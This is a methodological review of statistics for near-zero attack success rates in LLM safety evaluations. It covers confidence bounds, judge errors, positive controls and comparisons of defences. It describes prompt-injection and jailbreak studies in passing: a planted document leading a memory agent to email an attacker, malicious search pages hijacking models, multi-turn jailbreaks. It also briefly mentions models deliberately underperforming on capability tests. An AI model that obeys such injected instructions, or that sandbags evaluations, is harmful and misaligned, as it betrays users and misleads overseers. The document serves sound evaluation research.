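| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.55% to 7.00% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.62% to 6.97% |

The last three methods nearly agree, and under all three, 100 attempts without a success are compatible with a true rate of 3.5%. The Bayesian interval starts at 0.03% instead of zero only because it cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution, so its lower end is not evidence that the attack ever works. The prior also matters a lot when there are no successes. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the upper end for 0 of 100 from 3.6% to 2.5%.

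### The rule of three

After a clean result, the lower end of the interval is of no interest, so researchers can put the whole 5% error into the upper end. They then look for the rate p at which n attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After zero successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the rate p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 100 attempts, the rule gives 3%, and the exact value is 2.95%.

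*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), on when to declare a rate practically zero, uses the same equation as a test: if none of n attempts succeeds, (1 − ε)^n is the exact p-value for the hypothesis that the true rate is ε or higher. After 100 attempts with no successes, the p-value for a rate of 2% or more is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the data do not exclude a rate of 2%.

Readers need to know whether a bound is one-sided. For 0 of 33, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 8.7%, while the upper limit of the two-sided exact 95% interval is 10.6%. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models with tools, reports counts of this size. It labels each bound as one-sided and warns that a pair of them in brackets is not the usual 95% interval.

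### Simulations of small evaluations

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this interval works for small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

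Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also contained it too rarely. If all 100 attacks fail, every resample also consists of 100 failures, so a bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in that result. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every sample size. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to 95%, while the CLT formula fell short even with a correction for clustering.

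The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, most of which are far from zero. For a true rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such evaluations have no successes and produce an interval of zero width. A larger sample does not necessarily solve this, since 37% of evaluations with 1,000 attempts and a true rate of 0.1% also have no successes. Near zero, the expected number of successes is therefore a better guide to whether the interval is reliable than the number of attempts. Bowyer and colleagues put "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in their title but decline to name a sample size that is always enough.

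They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one, which is usually wider than necessary. That is good advice for describing a model's performance, but the exact bound is safer for claiming that a rate is below some limit. The exact interval guarantees at least the stated coverage, while the other two only come close on average. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 1%, the exact 95% interval contains the true rate 98% of the time, and the Wilson interval does so 92% of the time. After 0 successes in 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.6%, but a model with that true rate would produce no successes about 7% of the time, not 5%.

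### What a clean result can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the same arithmetic and asks which safety claims it supports. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is p, a benchmark of n independent requests will elicit no harmful responses with probability (1 − p)^n. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, since such a result would wrongly suggest that the model's rate is below p.

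| | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result on 520 requests | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| Chance of a clean result on 2,100 requests | Near 0 | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 harmful requests, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed contains 2,100. Zero harmful responses on AdvBench is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but a model that responds harmfully to one request in 1,000 would also get that result more often than not. The exact upper bound after 0 of 520 is 0.57%, or one in 174. A rate that high may be tolerable for insults but not for help with a biological weapon.

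The probability that a passing model has an attack success rate of 1% or more depends partly on how many of the tested models have such a rate. The 5% in the table is therefore not that probability, just as a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

#### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kaur compares an elevated rate with half that rate because safety reports often include claims that a harm was halved. Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and provides no evidence either way.

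Seeing no successful attacks in 520 requests is about 0.77 times as likely if the true success rate is an elevated 0.1% as it is if the rate is an acceptable 0.05%, since (0.999/0.9995)^520 is about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to about 44%.

The ratio of 0.77 is this weak partly because it compares two close hypotheses, a rate of 0.1% and a rate half that size. Comparing 0.1% with a rate of exactly zero would give a ratio of 0.999^520, or 0.59, for the same clean result. Neither ratio is strong evidence, but distinguishing 0.1% from half that rate is much harder than determining whether the harm ever occurs.

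At higher rates a clean result is far more informative. When distinguishing 1% from 0.5%, 138 clean requests halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. Kaur also derives how far the odds should fall. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The odds of the higher rate must then fall to 1 in 100 before deployment is the better choice. That takes 915 clean requests for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

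Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that any one result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent requests, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

#### When one harmful response says more than a clean result

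Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful response among the 520. These are the likelihood ratios for both outcomes:

| Elevated rate against acceptable rate | No harmful responses | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the third row, one harmful response multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. In the second row, a clean result divides the odds by 1.68 and is the stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln(2)/n, which is 0.13% for 520 requests. Below that rate, one harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result. This threshold falls as the benchmark grows, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 requests.

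Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence at every rate above the crossing point, with 1.4 times the weight of one harmful response at 1%. This is correct but easy to misread, because in the top row one harmful response is also evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. Kaur notes that one harmful response starts to favor the lower rate at twice the crossing rate. So for 520 requests, the two results favor different rates and the clean result is stronger only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

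A single harmful response, if other researchers can reproduce it, also shows that the model can produce that output. No number of harmless responses can rule this out, because a model that produces the output very rarely is nearly as likely to complete a benchmark without producing it as a model that never does.

#### Clean results from skilled attackers

A fixed list of requests is a weak test, and a skilled red team may learn much more from far fewer trials. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean requests to match that if the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign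 multiplies the odds by 0.67 instead. An attack with a high ASR is therefore useful for certification only if it succeeds much more often on unsafe models than on acceptable ones.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Evaluators can estimate the first by running the procedure on a model known to be unsafe, as a positive control, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the result. A trial here means a whole campaign, so an expert who makes 100 attempts, each adapted to the last response, has run one trial. A second trial starts over with a different expert or a new random seed and uses no information from the first.

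The quality of the search matters for the same reason when someone argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes such an argument as test results combined with an explanation of why the tests were sufficient. The explanation might include evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the ability and that the model did not deliberately underperform. The institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the level at which the model would need stronger safeguards.

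### Testing for the absence of a capability

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a one-sided hypothesis test to decide whether a capability is absent. The evaluators choose a threshold p₀, such as 1%, and the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at least p₀. They conclude that the capability is absent, meaning that the true success rate is below p₀, only if they observe few enough successes to reject the null hypothesis.

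With a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, a model passes the exact test if it has no successes in 299 attempts, at most one success in 473, or at most two in 628. Evaluators have to choose one of these rules in advance. The first needs the fewest attempts but fails many models whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing under the first rule, 92% under the second and 97% under the third. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass under the first rule only 22% of the time.

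Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version that checks the evidence after every attempt. They report that it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The sequential version builds on Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratio and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. Suppose the test compares success rates of 1% and 0.1% and allows about a 5% error in each direction. Each failed attempt then adds 0.009 to the total, each success subtracts 2.3, and the evaluators conclude that the rate is below 1% when the total reaches 2.94. That takes 326 attempts if all of them fail. One success cancels about 254 failures and raises the number of attempts needed to 581.

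If attacks on a model have a true success rate of 0.1%, there is a 72% chance that the first 326 all fail. Most tests of such a model therefore end after 326 attempts, about half of the 628 that the fixed test with similar power requires. The number cannot fall much further, because a rule that certifies models after n straight failures wrongly certifies a model with a true rate of 1% at least 0.99^n of the time. A rule with a 5% error rate therefore needs at least 299 attempts to certify a model. Sequential testing is most useful to a team that wants to tolerate a success or two without running 628 attempts each time, and it does not help a team that already uses the zero-success rule.

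Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for testing several capabilities at once and apply their tests to published evaluations. They conclude that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This fits Kaur's figures for benchmarks, since a policy claim about a catastrophic harm usually implies a threshold far below 1%.

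### From a rate per attempt to a rate per attacker

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. By the same calculation, the chance is 50% in 69 attempts and about 98% in 400.

A clean result is also limited evidence about persistent attackers. By the same formula, the 95% upper bound after n clean attempts is the rate p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who makes another n independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, 100 clean test attempts therefore rule out only chances of success above 95%. Showing with the same confidence that this attacker's chance is below 5% takes around 5,800 clean attempts,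 because the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the number of attempts can matter. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. Their language-model judge counted no successes when the model gave one response per request, but at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests when it gave 100. These results are compatible. If every request had about a 0.7% chance of success per response, half would succeed within 100 responses, but a single response to each of the 50 would still produce no successes about 71% of the time. The 50% figure may be somewhat too high, because the judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request. An informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%.

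#### The cost of trying again

A low attack success rate gives less protection when each attempt is cheap. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, proposes that evaluators divide the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost about $40, or $965 per success. An attacker would therefore pay about a quarter as much for a success on the first challenge, even though its success rate was lower.

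This measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing when they fail. Irregular points out that it suits others badly, such as a group attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the way in. For these attackers, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the average cost.

When a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success to report, so Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before they stopped. The rule of three converts that amount into a lower bound on the cost per success. If n runs at cost c each all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is above about nc/3, a third of the total spent. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 would cost an attacker at least about $3,300 per success, while one abandoned after $2 might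 cost as little as 67 cents.

Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's capability. That inference seems too strong when an evaluation has few runs. If the success rate on the first challenge were really 1.7%, a batch of 50 runs would contain no successes 42% of the time.

### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but requests differ in difficulty. An average rate of 1% per attempt could mean that every request has a 1% chance, in which case 90 attempts at each would succeed on about 60% of requests. It could also mean that one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 90 attempts at each would succeed on 1%. If an attacker only repeats the same attack, applying the formula to the average rate gives the highest possible figure, and the true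 figure may be far lower.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reports failures only by prompt. The model gave a worse response than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses for each prompt. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its responses failed, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses failed, which is 0.2% to 1.2%.

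Zero successes is also weaker evidence when requests are similar. Suppose 300 requests consist of 30 templates with ten variants each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.1. If success rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution, a model with a true average rate of 1% has a 12% chance of showing no successes, compared with 5% for independent requests. Reducing the 12% to 5% would take 43 templates, or 430 requests. Dividing the 300 requests by the design effect of 1.9 and applying the formula for independent requests gives 20%, which is too pessimistic. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly for this reason.

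The correlation also can't be estimated from a result with no successes, because every outcome is the same. Researchers have to estimate it from earlier data in which some attacks succeeded, or report the bound for several plausible values. The simplest conservative option is to count each template once, as *Why Didn't It Check?* does where that is informative. For 30 templates, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of templates with any success, instead of a bound of 1% on the success rate per request.

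An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Results from a fixed attack are then a poor guide to the next attempt. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a bound established during an assessment does not cover an adversary who behaves differently afterwards. A larger sample or a stricter test does not change this, so a developer who wants assurance after release has to keep monitoring.

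### Judge errors near zero

A judge that makes few mistakes can still account for most of a low ASR. With p as the true rate, and sensitivity as another name for the judge's true positive rate, the equation for the expected ASR is

expected observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose a model resists an attack completely, so p = 0. The evaluators collect 1,000 responses, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The expected observed rate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%. If the judge flags exactly 20 responses, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of zero. With 10,000 responses and the same observed rate, the interval would be narrower and would still exclude zero.

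With the same judge, higher true rates give these results:

| True rate | Expected observed rate | Share of flagged responses that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |

The judge's errors hardly affect the conclusion when the true attack success rate is 10%, but they make up most of the measured rate when the true rate is near zero. A reader then could not tell a perfectly robust model from one that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

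Researchers can solve the equation for p to correct the observed rate, but they need an accurate false-positive rate. If people check 200 responses to failed attacks and find that the judge flagged four as successes, the estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 5.0%. An observed attack success rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of 1.6% if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 2%. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses to failed attacks with no errors.

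Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If the judge's errors were independent, a false-positive rate of only 0.7% per response could have produced the entire 50% attack success rate that Nguyen and colleagues reported for Llama 2 after 100 responses. Their informal reading of the responses is the main reason to think that most of those successes were real.

When the observed rate is low, people can read every flagged response. Checking 20 responses takes little time and removes false positives, but it does not find successes that the judge missed. Missed successes are more dangerous than false positives because they can make a vulnerable model look safe. If a judge catches only half of true successes, observing 0 successes in 100 attempts gives an upper bound of 5.9% on the true rate, rather than 2.95%.

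People can look for missed successes directly by reading unflagged responses, but reading 300 without finding one shows only that fewer than about 1% are successes. Testing the judge on known successes from a weaker model takes less work. If the judge catches 45 of 50, the lower end of the exact interval for its sensitivity is 78%, and the upper bound on the attack success rate when it flags 0 of 100 responses rises only to about 3.8%. This works only if the known successes resemble those that the attack under test would produce. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned classifier counted many successes for one attack but none for another that often succeeded according to the language-model judge, so a zero from that classifier alone would have been weak evidence about the models.

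## Comparing attacks and defences when rates are near zero

Most attack studies compare two rates. When the measured rates are close to zero, the comparison can reveal little about the difference between them, even if researchers estimate both correctly. This is called a floor effect. For example, if an attack succeeds on none of 100 requests without a defence and on none of 100 with it, researchers can't tell from the data whether the defence is excellent or useless, because there were no successes for it to prevent.

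This problem begins well before a rate reaches zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a second model, on which attacks succeeded for about 15 of 100 behaviours without a safeguard. They tested whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same behaviours more consistently than the undefended model did from one run to the next. In the first two undefended runs, the correlation between outcomes was 0.504, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it, which matched their finding on the main model. A third run added two correlations, 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average to 0.304. Eight pairs exceeded that average, so the result no longer matched the finding on the main model. With so few successes, a few behaviours whose outcomes change between runs can move a correlation by more than the effect under study.

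### Three causes of a low rate

An attack success rate near zero can have three causes. The model may resist an attack that works elsewhere, the attack may be too weak to test anything, or the evaluation software may have failed to deliver the attack or been unable to record a success. All three can produce the same results, so neither a larger sample nor a statistical test on those results can distinguish them.

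Researchers need a positive control, a condition where they know the attack works. If the same attack, software and judge produce successes on a model known to be vulnerable, the attack can work and the software and judge can detect it. A zero on another model is then evidence that this model resists the attack. If the control fails too, the zero provides no evidence about the other model.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) has such a control, though an unplanned one. It tested 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts on six undefended models. Four models had an ASR of 0% by requests, but the same prompts succeeded 24 times on Phi-4 and 56 times on Granite 4.1, so the four zeros reflect resistance to those prompts. That resistance did not extend to attacks that spread the harmful goal over several turns of conversation. Under those attacks, the same four models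 had ASRs from 5% to 76% with a monitoring defence in place.

### A baseline of zero that was really 100%

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) studied AI agents that keep a memory between sessions. The attack plants an instruction in a document and succeeds if the agent emails the attacker's address. One experiment removed the tool that the agent uses to recall its memories. The registered plan was to replace any model whose attack success rate without a defence was below 10%, since a defence cannot lower a rate that is already near zero.

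Both models fell below the limit, with 0 successes in 76 runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 1 in 108 for GPT-5.1. Leong kept them, contrary to the plan, and later found a software bug. The code that saved memories discarded the attacker's instruction and stored only a short label, so the agents had nothing harmful to recall. After the fix, the attack succeeded in 50 of 50 runs on each model. In a related test, Leong put the bug back into the repaired script on the same day, and GPT-5.1 went from 10 successes in 10 runs to none in 10.

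The replacement rule was based on the assumption that a low rate was a property of the model. If Leong had followed it, the study would have discarded two fully vulnerable models and tested their replacements with the same faulty software. Without the recall tool, GPT-5.1 had an ASR of 74.7%, because it often found the planted document again by searching. Leong compared this with the false baseline of 0.9% and concluded, in an earlier published version of the paper, that removing the tool made the agent much less safe. Compared with the correct baseline of 100%, removing the tool seems to make the agent somewhat safer, but how much is uncertain because Leong collected the two sets of runs months apart and with different settings.

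A positive control on the undefended models would have exposed the bug at the start. But a control on one model does not always validate a zero on another. In a different experiment, Leong asked agents only to draft an email, and the attack succeeded in 0 of 40 runs on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on GPT-5.1 under the same conditions, so the test could detect a successful attack. The other three models sent an email of any kind in only 1 of their 120 runs, so they almost never reached the point where the attack could succeed. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the email, they also sent it to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. This follow-up was exploratory and changed two things at once, but it is enough to show that the earlier zeros were not due to resistance. Any study of agents can easily include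 a count of the runs that reach the step where the attack could succeed.

In Leong's first screen of 21 models, the malicious document was missing from the collection that the agents searched, so the attack never took place. The screen recorded 0 successes in 210 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.43% by the rule of three, but this bound can't be used as evidence that the models resist the attack.

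### Runs that produce no usable output

Software often counts a run without a readable result as a failed attack. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) gave a small open model a summarisation task that contained one of six kinds of injected instruction. The model obeyed one kind in 2 of 48 attempts and another in 1 of 48. But only 58% and 50% of the outputs for those two kinds, respectively, could be parsed as tool calls, which the model needed to make in order to act. The other outputs showed no sign of refusal, and Aljumaily and colleagues had not found the cause. They warn that the near-zero obedience "should not be read as robustness".

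For the second of these groups, the obedience rate could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the unreadable outputs were attempts to obey, to about 52%, if all of them were. A rate near the bottom is more plausible because the readable outputs were almost never obedient, but this assumes that the formatting failures were unrelated to the attack. In their later experiment with complete agents, unreadable or empty outputs ended 13% of the same model's attack episodes, so they describe its attack rates as lower bounds.

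Missing results can also make a defence look effective. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that a public benchmark reports an ASR of 0% when the server has rejected every request. A defence that causes more rejections would therefore appear to stop more attacks. They propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that produced no measurement. Even where they attributed a reduction in ASR to a defence, the agent made no tool call in 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks. In those cases, the agent may have become less active rather than better at recognising attacks.

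### How many attempts a comparison needs

When the attack works and the instrument is sound, low rates still make comparisons expensive. The sample-size formula for two separate groups gives these numbers for 80% power to detect a halving of the ASR by attempts, if the attempts are independent:

| True rates | Attempts in each group | Expected successes, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 | 47 |
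| 10% and 5% | 432 | 65 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 | 71 |

As the last column shows, detecting a halving of the success rate takes about 70 successes however rare they are, because at low rates nearly all the information is in the successes. Each tenfold drop in the baseline rate therefore requires about ten times as many attempts. If the baseline is exactly zero, no sample is large enough to detect a reduction.

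Errors by the judge can make differences between low attack success rates much harder to detect. *Agentic Security (2026)*, a review of automated security testing, gives the default pattern-matching judges in most testing software a sensitivity of roughly 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. With such a judge, a fall in the true rate from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 31.2% to 30.6%. Detecting it would take about 93,000 attempts per group, and a reader who saw a measured rate of 31% would have no reason to suspect that the true rate was near zero.

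### Defences tested where there is little to prevent

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, compared guards, which are classifiers that screen a request before the model sees it. In one test, the harmful request was in an image. Two of the guards could read only text, and one could also read images. The researchers tried each on 100 requests, with one model that refused most of them unaided and another that did not:

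| Outcome | No guard | Two text-only guards | Guard that reads images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked by the guard, resistant model | – | 0 and 0 | 99 |
| ASR by requests, resistant model | 6% | 4% and 4% | 0% |
| ASR by requests, vulnerable model | 60% | 59% and 61% | 2% |

On the resistant model, the attack success rates (ASRs) of 4% and 0% do not differ significantly (p = 0.12 by Fisher's exact test), although one guard blocked nothing and the other blocked almost everything. On the vulnerable model, the difference between the guards is obvious. Zhang and colleagues call the resistant model's baseline "floor-bound" and report the share of requests blocked instead of the ASR. On a third model, the system refused 91 of 100 image requests. The model produced all 91 refusals and the text-only guard blocked none of the requests, but reporting only the total would have made the guard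 appear effective.

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) evaluated a defence that removes suspicious pages from search results before a language model reads them. They tested whether malicious instructions in 104 such pages could hijack two small models, each under two system prompts. With and without the defence, each combination of model and prompt had no confirmed hijacks and four cases that the checks could not resolve. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the results cannot be used to estimate a reduction in attack success.

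They were right to stop there, because the study had no condition in which hijacking was known to work. The models may have resisted, or they may have been too weak to carry out the injected tasks. Five responses first looked like successes but failed the final check because the model had not performed the transformation the instruction required. This fits the explanation that the models were too weak.

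A baseline of zero can also make defences look harmful, because the rate can only stay the same or rise. Pratap and colleagues tested five defences on each of six models and found that 11 of the 30 resulting rates were above the same model's undefended rate. Seven of those 11 came from the four models that started at zero. The defences may not have caused some of these rises. One defence, a filter for statistically unusual text, flagged none of the prompts, so it cannot have stopped any. Yet Gemma 4's ASR was 5% with this filter and 0% without it, while Phi-4's was 11% with it and 24% without. These differences presumably come from variation between runs or in the judge's labels.

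### Fisher's exact test with few successes

When successes are rare, researchers usually use Fisher's exact test. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the true rates were equal. In two large groups of equal size, each success is equally likely to fall in either group. Five successes that all fall in one group therefore give a p-value of about 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.06, and six give about 0.03. With equal groups of 25 or more attempts each, a comparison with fewer than six successes in total cannot be significant at 0.05.

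When a defence eliminates an attack, power is easy to calculate because it is the probability that the undefended group produces at least six successes, the minimum for a significant difference. Leong's main experiment had 40 runs per condition, which gave it only 21% power to distinguish a 10% success rate from 0%. About 80 runs per condition would have given 80% power. At a baseline of 2%, the same power would take about 400 runs per condition.

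Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and extremely so when successes are few. If the true ASR is 1% in both of two groups of 100 attempts, the test gives a false positive less than 0.1% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. Boschloo's test, a less common alternative, also keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% and has somewhat more power, but neither test can make up for a lack of successes.

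In Leong's study, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 0 of 85 runs when the recall tool was present but returned nothing, and in 0 of 95 when the tool was missing. The p-value for this comparison is 1, as it is for any two groups without successes, whatever their sizes, so it is not evidence that the two conditions are equally safe.

The counts limit the absolute difference but barely constrain the ratio. An interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from 3.9 percentage points in favour of one condition to 4.3 in favour of the other, so a difference of 10 points is very unlikely. But if the true rates were 2% and 0.02%, a hundredfold difference, both groups would still have no successes about 18% of the time. The runs also repeat one scenario with one planted document, so even the limit on the absolute difference applies only to reruns of that scenario. The comparison with the undefended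 runs, where all 50 attacks succeeded, matters more. It suggests that both conditions block this attack on this model, although the runs came from different collections.

### Logistic regression when a group has no successes

Researchers often use logistic regression to account for several factors at once. It estimates effects on the logarithm of the odds. When a group has no successes, its odds are zero and their logarithm is minus infinity. This is a form of separation, in which some combination of factors perfectly predicts the outcome in the data.

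Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts without a defence and 0 of 100 with it. Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.000001. In ordinary logistic regression, the fit keeps improving as the defence's coefficient becomes more negative, so the software keeps lowering it until it stops at an arbitrary point. The output typically shows a coefficient around −20, a standard error in the hundreds or thousands and a p-value near 1. A reader who looks only at that p-value would conclude that the defence has no detectable effect, even though the data are strong evidence that it works.

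A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the defence, still works here, but it does not estimate the size of the effect. Firth's correction estimates it by adding a penalty that keeps every coefficient finite. For a simple comparison of two groups, this is the same as adding half a success and half a failure to each group. With this correction, the odds ratio in the example is 0.02.

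The added half successes are harmless here, but they distort the estimate when the data contain few or no real successes. For 0 of 85 against 0 of 95, Firth's correction gives an odds ratio of 1.12. This makes the success rate look lower in the larger group, but only because half a success is a smaller share of 95 runs than of 85. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 57, so the estimate is useless. The correction also pulls predicted rates towards 50%, which matters when the true rate is tiny. The standard version doesn't account for the similarity between repeated attempts at the same request.

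A Bayesian model can include that similarity and also gives finite estimates, because its prior makes enormous effects implausible. However, when a group has no successes, the prior largely determines the estimated size of the effect. In the same example, suppose the prior for the log odds ratio is a normal distribution centred on zero. The most probable odds ratio is 0.11 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 0.025 if it is 2.5, and 0.008 if it is 5. The defence helps under all three priors, but the estimates differ more than tenfold, so researchers should report results for several priors. They can avoid this problem if they need only the effect in percentage points, which here is a reduction of 20 points, with an interval from about 12 to 29.

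### Designs that avoid the floor

A stronger attack raises the baseline success rate, so there are more successful attacks for a defence to prevent. It also makes a zero in the defended condition less likely to mislead. Nasr and colleagues (cited by Aljumaily and colleagues) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. However, a stronger attack changes the estimand, the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. A defence may stop crude attacks and fail against sophisticated ones, and a developer who mostly faces crude attacks needs to know how it performs against both.

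Testing on a more vulnerable model, as Zhang and colleagues did, has a similar drawback. It shows what the guard can do, but a company that runs the resistant model may gain very little from installing it.

Researchers can instead measure an earlier or more graded outcome. Zhou and colleagues recorded how often a malicious page reached the ten results passed to the language model, and their defence lowered this rate from 85–94% to 14–16%, depending on the search method. Leong recorded separately whether an agent stored the malicious instruction and whether it acted on it. Such measures have more room to change, but their relevance depends on how closely they are linked to harm. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the malicious pages reached both models every time but caused no confirmed hijacks, so keeping them out had no demonstrated benefit for those models.

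Making more attempts per request also raises the share of requests broken at least once. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts break about 39% of requests. A defence that halves the chance per attempt lowers this to 22%, and detecting the difference takes about 108 requests per group. That is 5,400 attempts per group, slightly more than the roughly 4,700 needed to compare independent attempts directly, because counting only whether a request broke discards information. Repeated attempts reduce the number of requests needed, which helps because requests are often scarce, but each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to record a false positive.

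### Dropping the conditions with no successes

Leaving out models or attacks with a baseline of zero after seeing the results biases the comparison, even though these cases seem to contain no information about the defence. Suppose a team tests a useless defence on many models, with 50 attempts per model in each condition and a true ASR of 2% throughout. By chance, 36% of the models have no successes without the defence. If the team drops those models, the average baseline among the rest rises to 3.1% while the average with the defence stays at 2%, so the defence appears to prevent 36% of successful attacks.

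The bias arises because the team selects models by their baseline results alone, which keeps baselines that were high partly by luck. Dropping only the models with no successful attacks in either condition treats both conditions alike, so it would not make a useless defence look effective. It would still exaggerate a real effect in percentage points, because it removes models that showed no change.

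Dropping zero baselines also removes the results in which a defence could raise the ASR but not lower it. In Pratap and colleagues' study, the Erase-and-Check defence barely changed the average ASR over all six models (13.3% without it and 13.2% with it). Over the two models with a baseline above zero, it lowered the average from 40% to 31.5%. Three of the increases came from the other four models.

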